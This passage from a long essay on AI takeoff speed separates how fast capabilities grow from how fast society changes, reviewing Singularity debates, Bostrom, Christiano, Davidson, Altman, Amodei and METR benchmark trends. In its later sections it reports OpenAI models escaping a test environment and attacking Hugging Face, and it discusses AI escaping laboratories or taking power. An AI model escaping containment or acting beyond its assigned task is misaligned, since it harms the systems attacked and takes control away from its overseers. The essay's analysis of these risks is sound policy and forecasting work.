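Here *C* is the size of the computer science community (people and machines), *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, *R* is the rate of spending on AI, and *A* is a constant. Spending adds machine researchers. A larger community makes the price of computing fall faster, which adds still more researchers. Both *C* and *x* start at 1, and *x* initially doubles every four years.

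If *R* is 1, each year's spending would, at the starting price, add machines equal to the original community, and *C* becomes infinite in less than five years. If *R* is 0.1, it takes about eleven years, and if *R* is 0.01, a little over twenty-one. So cutting spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long.

Sandberg pointed out that the model covers one technical community, not technological growth in general, although its graph looks like a sudden transformation of the whole world. He did think it plausible that such rapid progress in computing would profoundly influence society. He also reported the physicist Kay Hamacher's objection that similar models by Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil were too coarse because they left out coordination problems, competition, resource allocation and sociological issues. More had used much the same factors to argue for a slow transition.

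Damien Sullivan's remark about the novelist and the economist shows that a second axis for society would not always be enough. In another of the posts by Finney and colleagues, Sullivan argued that Western firms were already superhuman in one sense, since no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747. He thought that linking people's brains directly would be revolutionary for individuals, but that the organisations above them would work much as before, only more efficiently. The novelist and the economist would both be measuring society, but only the novelist would say that it had changed beyond recognition.

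In the same debate, Mitchell Porter suggested a better picture, a matrix with a separate axis for every question on which the scenarios differed. Each cell would be one possible future, and an empty cell would be a kind of future that nobody had worked out yet. If capability speed and social speed had been two of the axes, people would have had to decide where their own forecasts belonged. But nobody in the published debate put More's two questions into Porter's matrix.

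### What each profession found natural

More thought that people treated the two speeds as one partly because of their training. He wrote that the idea of superintelligence transforming the world overnight "comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist". A programmer can change a line of code and see the result within a minute, and if the change works, every copy of the program can have it by the evening. An economist spends much of her time on things that change slowly, such as factories with thirty years of life left in them and workers who are reluctant to move house.

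Yudkowsky's mock-biblical history of the debate, posted near its end, makes a similar point about everyone. In it, each expert comes to know the Singularity in the words he loves. Vinge, a mathematician, sees self-reference and the breakdown of models. Drexler, who works on tiny machines that move in billionths of a second, talks about high-speed intelligence. Hanson, an economist, says, "Verily this foolishness is unlike all the laws of economics which I know". The science-fiction writers have watched the government ruin the space programme, so they expect a lack of infrastructure to defeat the superintelligent. Yudkowsky writes that he himself loved intelligence and therefore "exalted the Singularity above all other things".

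Yudkowsky meant it as a joke, and thirteen commentators would be a poor sample anyway. The pattern also has exceptions. Hanson had worked for years as an AI researcher before he became an economist, and he still did not expect an overnight change. Sandberg, who came from computing and neuroscience, wrote the most detailed comment on how technology spreads. More's explanation probably accounts better for what people left out than for what they concluded. A computer scientist who had never thought about how a firm reorganises itself would have had no particular reason to consider separately how long that takes.

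### The needs of a story

Several of the people who shaped the idea wrote fiction, and Vinge used stories to explain it. His standard example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's "Blood Music", which he used for its speed. The story is an unusual case because the same cells do the thinking and the building, so a reader who learns about hard takeoffs from it won't see the gap between having a design and carrying it out.

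A fast transition also makes an easier plot. A story about a machine that wakes up and remakes the world in a week has a beginning and an end, and the same few characters can be present for both. A story about thirty years of planning applications and retraining courses would be harder to sell. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people come out of stasis to find the human race gone, and argue about what happened to it. The transition takes place while they are in stasis, so Vinge never had to say how long each part of it took.

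Vinge had other reasons to keep superhuman intelligence out of sight. A writer who believes that superhuman minds are beyond human understanding cannot easily use one as the main character. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he divided the galaxy into zones with different limits on intelligence. He explained in his replies that technical progress in the Slow Zone levels off after a few hundred years, and that people there look back on our time as an "era of failed dreams". The zones gave him what he called a playing field for trying out different possibilities. He also said it was "always safer" to give a claim to a character, and admitted that he could not remember whether he had done so with one claim about life after the Singularity or had made it himself.

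Broderick (2012) openly uses the same method. He calls "what if" the basic opening move of science fiction, then asks what if accelerating technology is rushing us into a Singularity. A novelist can explore a premise without defending it. Readers of a forecast should expect a defence, but they may not ask for one if they first met the idea in a novel.

Fiction is only part of the explanation, though. It made a sudden takeoff more vivid and supplied the example that Vinge kept returning to, but it did not prevent anybody from imagining a slow one. Vinge told Porter that a science-fiction writer could find stories in almost every cell of his matrix, and Stross's *Accelerando* is about a soft takeoff.

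### The comparison with apocalypse

In many stories about the end of the world, a power arrives from outside and transforms everything as it arrives, so nobody asks how long the change takes to spread. A person who pictured superintelligence this way would have no reason to separate its arrival from its effects.

People inside the movement saw the resemblance early. More wrote in 1998 that the Singularity combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and that an idea with so much appeal needed critical examination. Sandberg worried that the concept "fits in too well with our memetic receptors", meaning that human minds are too ready to accept ideas like it. He thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of his three versions, because people could come to see it as destiny and feel helpless. Peter McCluskey, another commentator, thought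 the mathematical associations of the word "Singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to replace an S-shaped curve, which takes time to rise, with a square wave, which jumps from one level to another. He suggested "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked it, but noted that it had religious associations too.

The novelist David Brin placed Vinge in a long line of people who had put their faith in one branch of knowledge, including Marxists, Freudians, eugenicists, and enthusiasts for nuclear power, space colonies and encryption. He thought such dreams often came with contempt for ordinary society and a belief that salvation lay outside it. Brin nevertheless said he believed a singularity was highly likely. His reason was that weapons of mass destruction were spreading and "the alternative is simply too awful to accept", which is a reason to hope for a singularity but not evidence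 that one will happen.

Some believers deliberately used religious language. In his comment for the debate, Yudkowsky called the final stage of the Singularity the "Techno-Rapture" or "Final Dawn". He described a first stage that could last a generation, in which wealth rises and societies break apart, and a second in which an AI improves itself, perhaps in a fraction of a second. He then declared that human civilisation would not survive, arguing that our assumptions about ordinary life rest on evolution, large-scale physics and the game theory, or strategic logic, of mortal beings, and that none of these principles would survive. The fraction of a second refers only to the software's improvement, but a reader could easily apply it to the Final Dawn, the end of the world as people know it. According to *Excerpts from The Spike*, Vinge told an audience that some fans had formed a 2014 Club,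 and added with a smile that the day to look forward to was 13 May.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and technology, later argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular works by Moravec and Kurzweil resemble ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, people feel out of place in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and hope to live there in new and better bodies. The sociologist James Hughes, who has also helped lead the transhumanist movement, used the distinction in Christian theology between premillennialists and postmillennialists. Premillennialists expect Christ to return before a thousand years of peace and bring them about suddenly, while postmillennialists expect people to build the age of peace gradually, with Christ returning at its end.

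This distinction limits how much the comparison can explain. Religious hopes come in fast and slow versions, so religious thinking does not by itself lead to a belief in overnight change. That belief best fits the premillennial version, where the arrival of the saviour and the remaking of the world are a single act. Resemblances are also easy to find. Vinge's "blink of an eye" sounds like St Paul's promise that the dead will rise "in the twinkling of an eye", but it is also an ordinary phrase for something quick.

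The origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Suppose a man loves snow and predicts it every morning from November to March. His forecasts are no evidence about the weather, because he would make them anyway, but on some mornings it will snow, and we have to look at the clouds to find out which. The same applies to a person who believes in a fast transition because it satisfies a wish for immortality. His confidence should not persuade anyone, but his arguments about assemblers or self-improving software should be judged as if somebody else had made them.

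In his reply to Brin, Vinge wrote that he suspected he had come to the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that fitted "some kind of inner needs". He added that any thinker who denies such a bias is "at least self-deceiving". When he read Yudkowsky's case that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, he wanted to say "Yes, yes!" But he noticed that many of the most successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true. He added that the claims are sometimes true, and that people would have to watch what happened.

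Sceptics can have comfortable beliefs as well. Yudkowsky accused people who accepted great change in a million years, but not soon, of believing it would happen "at a speed I'm comfortable with". Hanson could fairly have replied that he had given reasons that did not depend on his comfort. It is harder to accuse More of this, because he wanted to become a superintelligence himself and still argued that the world would change slowly.

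## What "takeoff speed" came to mean, and what turns on it

After 2010, writers on AI risk tried to replace "hard" and "soft" with definitions that people could check against dates or economic output figures. These definitions were more exact than those in Vinge's 2005 talk, but they did not all refer to the speed of the same change.

### Bostrom's clock

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom measured a takeoff from the first machine of roughly human-level intelligence to one far more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He was measuring the speed of capability growth, so a takeoff counts even if nobody outside the laboratory notices it.

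Bostrom's endpoint for takeoff is hard to reach. In the fast-jump world, the system outclasses every living scientist by 8 March, but by his definition its takeoff might not be over, because all of those scientists working together might still outthink it.

Like Vinge, Bostrom cared about the length of the transition because a longer one gives people more time to react and to test each system before building a stronger one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on his chapter about speed, reports that he thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but could not exclude a slow one. He expected people to put more effort into AI during the transition, and each improvement to become easier. The notes set out this argument step by step but do not accept it.

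### Christiano's doublings

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a test of takeoff speed based solely on world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent recently, so even a "slow" takeoff includes four years of growth at about six times the usual rate.

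Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than a better one. A slightly worse version of AGI would have almost as large an effect as AGI itself, so the economy should grow by perhaps 50 per cent a year before it grows by 100 per cent. He thought the gap between the two was likely to be years. He accepted that nuclear weapons were a large exception to this pattern.

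Christiano thought the best objection to his view came from evolution. Chimpanzees are not so different from us, yet they can't do engineering at all. If the last system before AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would do little for the economy. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies will train every generation of AI to be useful. This is a good answer if training can make AI more useful at every stage, but it would fail if some ability that most jobs need appeared only at the end.

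Christiano's test is therefore about the speed of social change, both before and after superhuman AI. He thought the main dispute was whether the world would already be in upheaval when superintelligence arrived, or would look much like 2018 except that one laboratory was about to overtake everybody.

Four years and one year are somewhat arbitrary choices. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* generalises the test by dividing each doubling time by the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson called a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. The four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, so the industrial revolution falls between fast and slow. None of the five doublings since then has had a ratio as high as 2.

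### Barnett's list

By 2020 "takeoff speed" had so many definitions that Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, made a list of them. When he asked people who argued for a slow or fast takeoff to define the term, they often gave a meaning he had not expected.

Besides Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions, Barnett included Hanson's side of the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Many people called Hanson's side "slow", although it concerned whether one project could race ahead, not how fast the economy would grow. Barnett's preferred term, "continuous" takeoff, means that progress stays close to what past trends would predict, however steep those trends are. A continuous takeoff could therefore still finish in six months and happen mostly inside one company.

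Tobias Baumann proposed measuring how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises. He also allowed for measures of time other than the calendar, such as "political time", in which a year counts as ten if institutions change as much as they normally do in a decade. A transition could then be short by the calendar and still soft, if governments changed quickly enough to keep up. Political time would be useful to know, but nobody has a way to measure it.

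Even careful teaching material can still combine both speeds in one definition. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a section of a current AI safety textbook, defines takeoff speed as how quickly AI systems become dramatically more powerful "and cause major societal changes". A student who learned the term from this definition could not say whether the fast-jump world had a fast takeoff.

### Davidson's two takeoffs

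Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* gave the two speeds separate names. The speed of **capabilities takeoff** is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence. The speed of **impact takeoff** is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one. Davidson put a significant economic effect at about $5 trillion a year of extra output. A transformative effect meant a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as economic growth ten times as fast. This is close to the distinction More made in 1998, except that both of Davidson's intervals begin before AI reaches the human level.

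He thought that fast capabilities takeoff made fast impact takeoff more likely, but that either could happen without the other. After a fast capabilities takeoff, rules and safety concerns might keep superhuman AI out of most workplaces and give way only over many decades. Or AI might improve slowly while rules prevented nearly all economic use of it, and then affect the world all at once when a system that nobody controlled suddenly took power.

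Davidson thought impact takeoff was probably the more important of the two but harder to forecast, so his main figure is for capability takeoff. It measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Tasks are weighted by their economic value in 2020. In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, "readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. A hospital that could hand its record-keeping to AI in nine months but chooses not to counts the same as one that has done so. The measure therefore accounts for the ordinary work of installing AI, but not for delays caused by reluctance, politics or law.

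The starting point is worth about $10 trillion a year, because roughly half of a $100 trillion world economy goes to pay for labour. Davidson then estimated the length of the interval in stages:

1. Training the later system would take about 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as training the earlier one.
2. If people did all the research, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, and the gap would take eight years to close.
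3. If AI also sped up the research and the economy that pays for it, a fuller simulation took five years.
4. When he let the uncertain inputs vary, the median was three years.

He personally gave a 10 per cent chance that it would take less than about four months and a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than twenty years.

*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of Davidson's slides, shows that in the model world output was doubling every 21 years ten years before AI could automate everything. Five years before, it was doubling every eight years, and one year before, about every eight months. Output follows capability this closely because the model assumes no delay between developing an AI system and using it. Davidson's own guess, which allowed for such delays, was that in a world where people stayed in control, actual use of AI might take about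 ten years to go from 20 per cent of economic tasks to more than 95 per cent. He held the view weakly, but if it is right, social change would take about three times as long as the growth in capability.

### One future under three definitions

Suppose AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks on 1 January 2030 and all of them on 1 January 2040. A week after that, the best system is far more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Firms adopt AI throughout the 2030s. World output doubles between 2034 and 2038, and doubles within a single year for the first time in 2041.

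By Bostrom's measure, the takeoff begins with human-level AI in January 2040 and ends a week later, so it is fast. By Davidson's main measure, it takes ten years. He set no boundary between fast and slow for this measure, but he gave an 80 per cent chance to a takeoff shorter than ten years, so this one is slow by the standard of his forecast. It is also slow by Christiano's test, because a four-year doubling comes well before the first one-year doubling.

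The next example keeps the machines the same and changes only how the economy adopts them. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. The AI part can grow smoothly for years while it is too small to noticeably affect the total. Suppose that in January 2035 the AI part produces 0.1 units of output and quadruples every year, while the rest produces 100 units and grows by 3 per cent a year.

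| January | AI part | Everything else | Total | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0.1 | 100 | 100.1 | – |
| 2036 | 0.4 | 103 | 103.4 | 3% |
| 2037 | 1.6 | 106.1 | 107.7 | 4% |
| 2038 | 6.4 | 109.3 | 115.7 | 7% |
| 2039 | 25.6 | 112.6 | 138.2 | 19% |
| 2040 | 102.4 | 115.9 | 218.3 | 58% |
| 2041 | 409.6 | 119.4 | 529.0 | 142% |

The first one-year doubling begins in mid-2039. Output has risen by only two-thirds over the previous four years, so the takeoff is now fast on Christiano's test. Bostrom's and Davidson's answers haven't changed, because machines gain each capability at the same time as before.

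If the AI part tripled every year instead of quadrupling, a four-year doubling would come first, and Christiano's test would again give "slow". The test is a good description of what people would live through but a poor guide to how smoothly the technology improved. Kokotajlo's objection that control might pass to AI before output changes noticeably also applies to the test.

### The trouble with "slow"

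Christiano's label also caused confusion. In 2024, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* complained that people were using "slow" to mean smooth, while newcomers naturally took it to mean that superintelligence was a long way off. But a smooth path may get there sooner. If AI helps with AI research at every stage, each system speeds up the development of the next, whereas on a sharp path AI gives little help until near the end.

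Suppose superintelligence needs ten more steps of research and each step takes people two years. If AI gives no help until the last step and then finishes it in a day, superintelligence arrives after eighteen years. If AI instead makes each step a fifth shorter than the one before, the steps take 2 years, 1.6 years, 1.3 years and so on, and the total is less than nine years. The second path takes about half as long, though most people would call it slow because no step is sudden.

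The complaint mattered in practice because policymakers were starting to hear the terms. An official who was told that most experts expected a slow takeoff might reasonably put the subject off until after the next election. One commenter recalled people who had dismissed Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff as science fiction and recommended Christiano's slow one as more sensible. But the commenter described Christiano's version as "like the industrial revolution but 100x faster". If the industrial revolution took 150 years, that would be eighteen months. Another commenter thought Christiano had expected more like five to ten years.

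The post proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or a return to "soft" and "hard". Others suggested continuous and discontinuous, steep and shallow, long and short, and even tortoise and hare. Returning to "soft" and "hard" would revive the uncertainty about whether the words refer to machines or to society. The problem with "smooth", as a reply to the post pointed out, is that smooth progress could still come as a shock to most people. If the first transformative system needs a third as much training as the first superhuman one, steady growth in computing power could carry AI from one to the other in about a year.

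Several commenters preferred to drop the adjectives, name a starting point and an endpoint, and give the time between them. One wanted to know how much time would pass between senior officials realizing what is coming and AI systems becoming able to take over the world. Both moments are hard to date, but with an answer a government would know roughly how long it had. A figure such as "two years" also can't be misread as a claim that progress will be smooth or that the transition is far off.

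People had already based strategies on these terms. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* attributes to OpenAI the view that it is safest to reach AGI soon, provided that the takeoff is slow and continuous. One common reason is that if AGI comes early, there will be fewer spare chips to run millions of copies of a human-level system. "Slow" here refers to the growth of AI capabilities, so someone who took it to mean slow change in jobs or schools would be agreeing to a different plan.

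### Short timelines and long lags

Ajeya Cotra, whose model of AI timelines Davidson extended, has argued that different views of takeoff explain much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. A decade ago, people disagreed about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Now even people who are not much worried about catastrophe often expect AGI within ten years or say that it is already here. Cotra suspects that many of them expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world.

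To show the difference, she asks us to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make each calendar year.

On the fast view, physical technology changes very little for some months while AI improves itself, and then centuries of progress arrive within months or even days. On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work of making its own chips and equipment, so the speedup builds over several years. Many sceptics would expect only a little more than one year of progress per year, or would expect AI just to keep research from slowing down.

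Takeoff speed affects how much advantage a country gains from a lead in AI. If AI delivers a century of technological progress in a few months, a country with a six-month lead could have weapons its rivals would otherwise not face for generations. If the sceptics are right, the same lead would put the country only about six months ahead in technology.

Cotra's question shows clearly that people disagree, but not why. A person who answers "two years" may believe that superhuman AI is decades away, or that it will come in a week but laboratories, mines and permits will then delay its effects for decades. Those beliefs need different evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption, for example, supports the second much better than the first. Cotra also notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder kind of AGI in mind, so part of the long lag they predict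 is the time needed to finish building the stronger kind.

### Altman's gentle singularity

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025), but he did not say what had taken off. Kahn (2025), reporting the claim for Fortune in *Past the event horizon?*, took the event horizon to mean the point where AI begins to improve itself. The essay partly supports that reading, since Altman called scientists' use of AI for AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also imagined AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. These claims describe a high capability speed.

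Only the social side of Altman's forecast is gentle. He thought that people would still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s, and that people get used to each new ability very quickly. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but also expected society to become rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He thought gradual changes would add up to a new social contract over decades.

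Altman joined the two by describing progress as one smooth curve, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is a fair description of how exponential growth feels to people living through it. But a single curve cannot show whether institutions are keeping up, and the essay's evidence that they will is mostly that people have adapted before. People had several generations to adapt to the industrial revolution, whereas Altman was writing about a period in which physicists might finish high-energy physics one year and space colonisation might begin the next.

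A year later Altman went further, saying in a podcast interview, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The interview came out shortly after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, disagreed that this was a singularity. He said the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down.

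Quiroz-Gutierrez points out a difficulty with Altman's version. If the singularity can begin while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, each new thing AI can do may count as a sign that it has arrived. Kurzweil's version at least gave a date and described a break that people were supposed to recognise. Altman's statement is easier to assess as two claims, since someone could accept that AI is improving very fast but doubt that society will absorb the result without much trouble.

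### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) was unusually clear that he meant the speed at which companies improve the capabilities of AI models. He wanted them to slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", though he said progress would still seem fast. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack showed what agents might do beyond their assigned task. He thought more powerful agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

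Amodei's proposal depends on how fast new models appear compared with how fast researchers can make them safe. Suppose a new generation of models appears every three months, and it takes six months to understand a generation well enough to make it safe. After a year, companies have built four generations and researchers have dealt with two. The researchers can keep up only if new generations come half as often or the safety work takes half as long. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

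The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

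Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of several rival laboratories supported the proposal, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and China treated it as an attempt to hold the country back.

Amodei repeated in November that stopping or pausing development would be neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. A slowdown that long would require an international agreement, and he wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible to help bring one about. Both men are arguing about capability speed. They disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs, and a forecast of how quickly firms will adopt AI would not help settle that.

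### What each kind of policy can change

Limits on how fast laboratories train more capable models affect capability speed, while rules about where hospitals, banks or schools may use AI affect social speed. Retraining schemes and income support affect how people fare during the change, and may also alter how quickly it happens.

Earlier in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed separate tools for separate problems. It calls for independent tests of the most powerful models and for a government power to block the release of dangerous ones. For employment, it suggests tax incentives for firms that keep their staff, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. Amodei also wanted medicines to arrive faster. Drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the approval process, and he feared that a surge of AI-designed drugs would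 overwhelm it. His hopes for slower job losses and faster medicines are consistent, because a government can set the pace of different social changes separately.

A laboratory barred from releasing a model might still use it internally to build the next one. A power to block release would then slow social change but barely slow capability growth. Embedded evaluators could partly address this problem because they would examine training as well as release.

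Rules that limit deployment can also make later change more abrupt. If AI improves for ten years while the law keeps it out of most workplaces, employers will be able to adopt ten years of improvements at once when the law changes. Davidson thought laboratories might produce a similar effect by keeping their best systems for research until those systems were superhuman, and only then trying to sell them everywhere. Holding systems back would also prevent some of the minor accidents that people might otherwise learn from.

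For the same reason, slow economic growth does not mean that AI capability is growing slowly. The economy could keep growing at 3 per cent while a laboratory's internal systems overtook the best human researchers, and a finance ministry that tracked only output would not notice.

Slow progress in AI capability does not guarantee slow social change either. If every laboratory stopped improving its models tomorrow, firms would still need years to put the existing ones to use, and some occupations could shrink quickly in that time. Delaying next year's model would not help a translator whose clients are switching to last year's. Wage insurance might help her, but it would not address the risk of an AI system escaping from a laboratory.

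Preparing for attacks and breakdowns is useful in either case. A hospital that has repaired its software and can run for a week on paper records is safer whether dangerous AI arrives in one year or in ten. But how long the repairs take depends on the hospital's staff and budget, so slower capability growth helps only if the hospital keeps making repairs during the extra time.

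## Measuring the two speeds separately

A government that wanted to slow the growth of AI capability, or to help people through the social changes, would first need to know how fast each is happening. Measuring a speed requires a starting point, an end point and a unit. Paul David had all three when he tracked the share of factory power that came from electric motors, and anyone with the same records could check his figures.

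Capability speed is how quickly AI goes from human-level to superhuman, but people disagree about where either level begins, and ability has no natural unit. Social speed is how quickly society is transformed once superhuman AI exists. Nobody had built superhuman AI by November 2026, and "transformed society" has no precise definition. Researchers therefore use test scores as a proxy for capability, and surveys of who uses AI and what they gain from it as a proxy for social change.

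### The missing start mark

Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the best Go players in 2016, but in 2026 they still misunderstood fairly simple requests. Suppose AI passes the best humans at mathematics in 2026, at programming in 2028 and at managing people in 2034, and is superhuman at nearly everything by 2035. The transition lasts nine years if counted from mathematics, seven from programming, and one from management.

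METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended a measure designed for software tasks to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar trends but very different levels of ability. METR expects the length of task that AI can manage to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

AI performance can vary widely even within a single job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. An OpenAI researcher could therefore judge the agents competent or poor depending on which of these tasks she gave them.

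OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Noam Brown, who works at OpenAI, said that it "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed that the model solves extremely hard problems, but complained that it has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Both could be right, which makes it hard to say when AI reached human level.

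Some people think AGI has already arrived. At the launch of the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may later decide AGI was created around then. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the organisers of one test the company cited did not accept a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

### METR's task horizons

The best-known capability series uses a "50% time horizon" instead of the term "human-level". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this metric, which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours, though the model itself may finish in ten minutes.

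METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, runs each AI agent several times on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at two hours and *b* at 1, the agent succeeds at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

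The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. Suppose a new model improves only on long tasks, and the best fit moves to *h* = 3 and *b* = 0.6. The task length at which the curve gives 80 per cent success falls from 30 minutes to 18, though the model is no worse at short tasks. METR (2026) warned about this in a January note on the measure's limitations, and added that estimating from a horizon how much AI speeds up research would need much richer data, such as recordings of people at work.

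The horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was around 110 minutes. After correcting a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of five to 66 hours. In May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and added a warning to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the range tested, so METR has to estimate it by extending the curve past the data.

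The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January METR (2026) re-estimated the same 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This raises the growth estimate from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added much longer tasks, and the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information, a technology news site, for a task length of about a working week for recent models and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Those numbers are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than METR's earlier ones.

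METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### A working week or three hours?

OpenAI's records of its own research give a much shorter horizon than the figure of about forty hours from METR's tests. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50 per cent horizon of roughly three hours or less. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI and Google data to argue that real work is messier than the tests, and that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do.

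Part of the difference may arise because METR's experts start with no knowledge of the project, as a new employee would. A task that takes them eight hours might take an experienced colleague two. Still, METR itself has found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Naam is probably right that the test results overstate what the same agents could do in an ordinary office.

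Naam is less clearly right about the rate of improvement. He measures the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80 per cent of the time, and finds that it grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But the agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October, which is higher than the 23 per cent they managed on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. The agents seem to be getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable.

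### Three other test series

The Capabilities Index that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its scale is arbitrary. Globaia, a website that charts the index, explains that Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score means something only when compared with another model's. Epoch also refits the whole index when it adds models, which can move old scores by a few points.

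The best score has risen linearly, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the pace had nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, though its earliest data are very uncertain. METR's horizon grew exponentially over much the same period, which is consistent with a linear rise in the score because exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

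FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, also run by Epoch. The best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent roughly fourteen months later. Epoch corrected the set in between, so the two scores aren't from exactly the same test. The gain is still remarkable, but a test that a model has nearly solved can't measure the next improvement.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. In tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different "harness", the software that presents each puzzle to the model and manages its memory. That harness used features designed by OpenAI, so only the lower score is a fair comparison with other companies' models. Part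 of the improvement from 0.5 to 99.9 per cent came from the software around the model.

### Who uses AI, and for what

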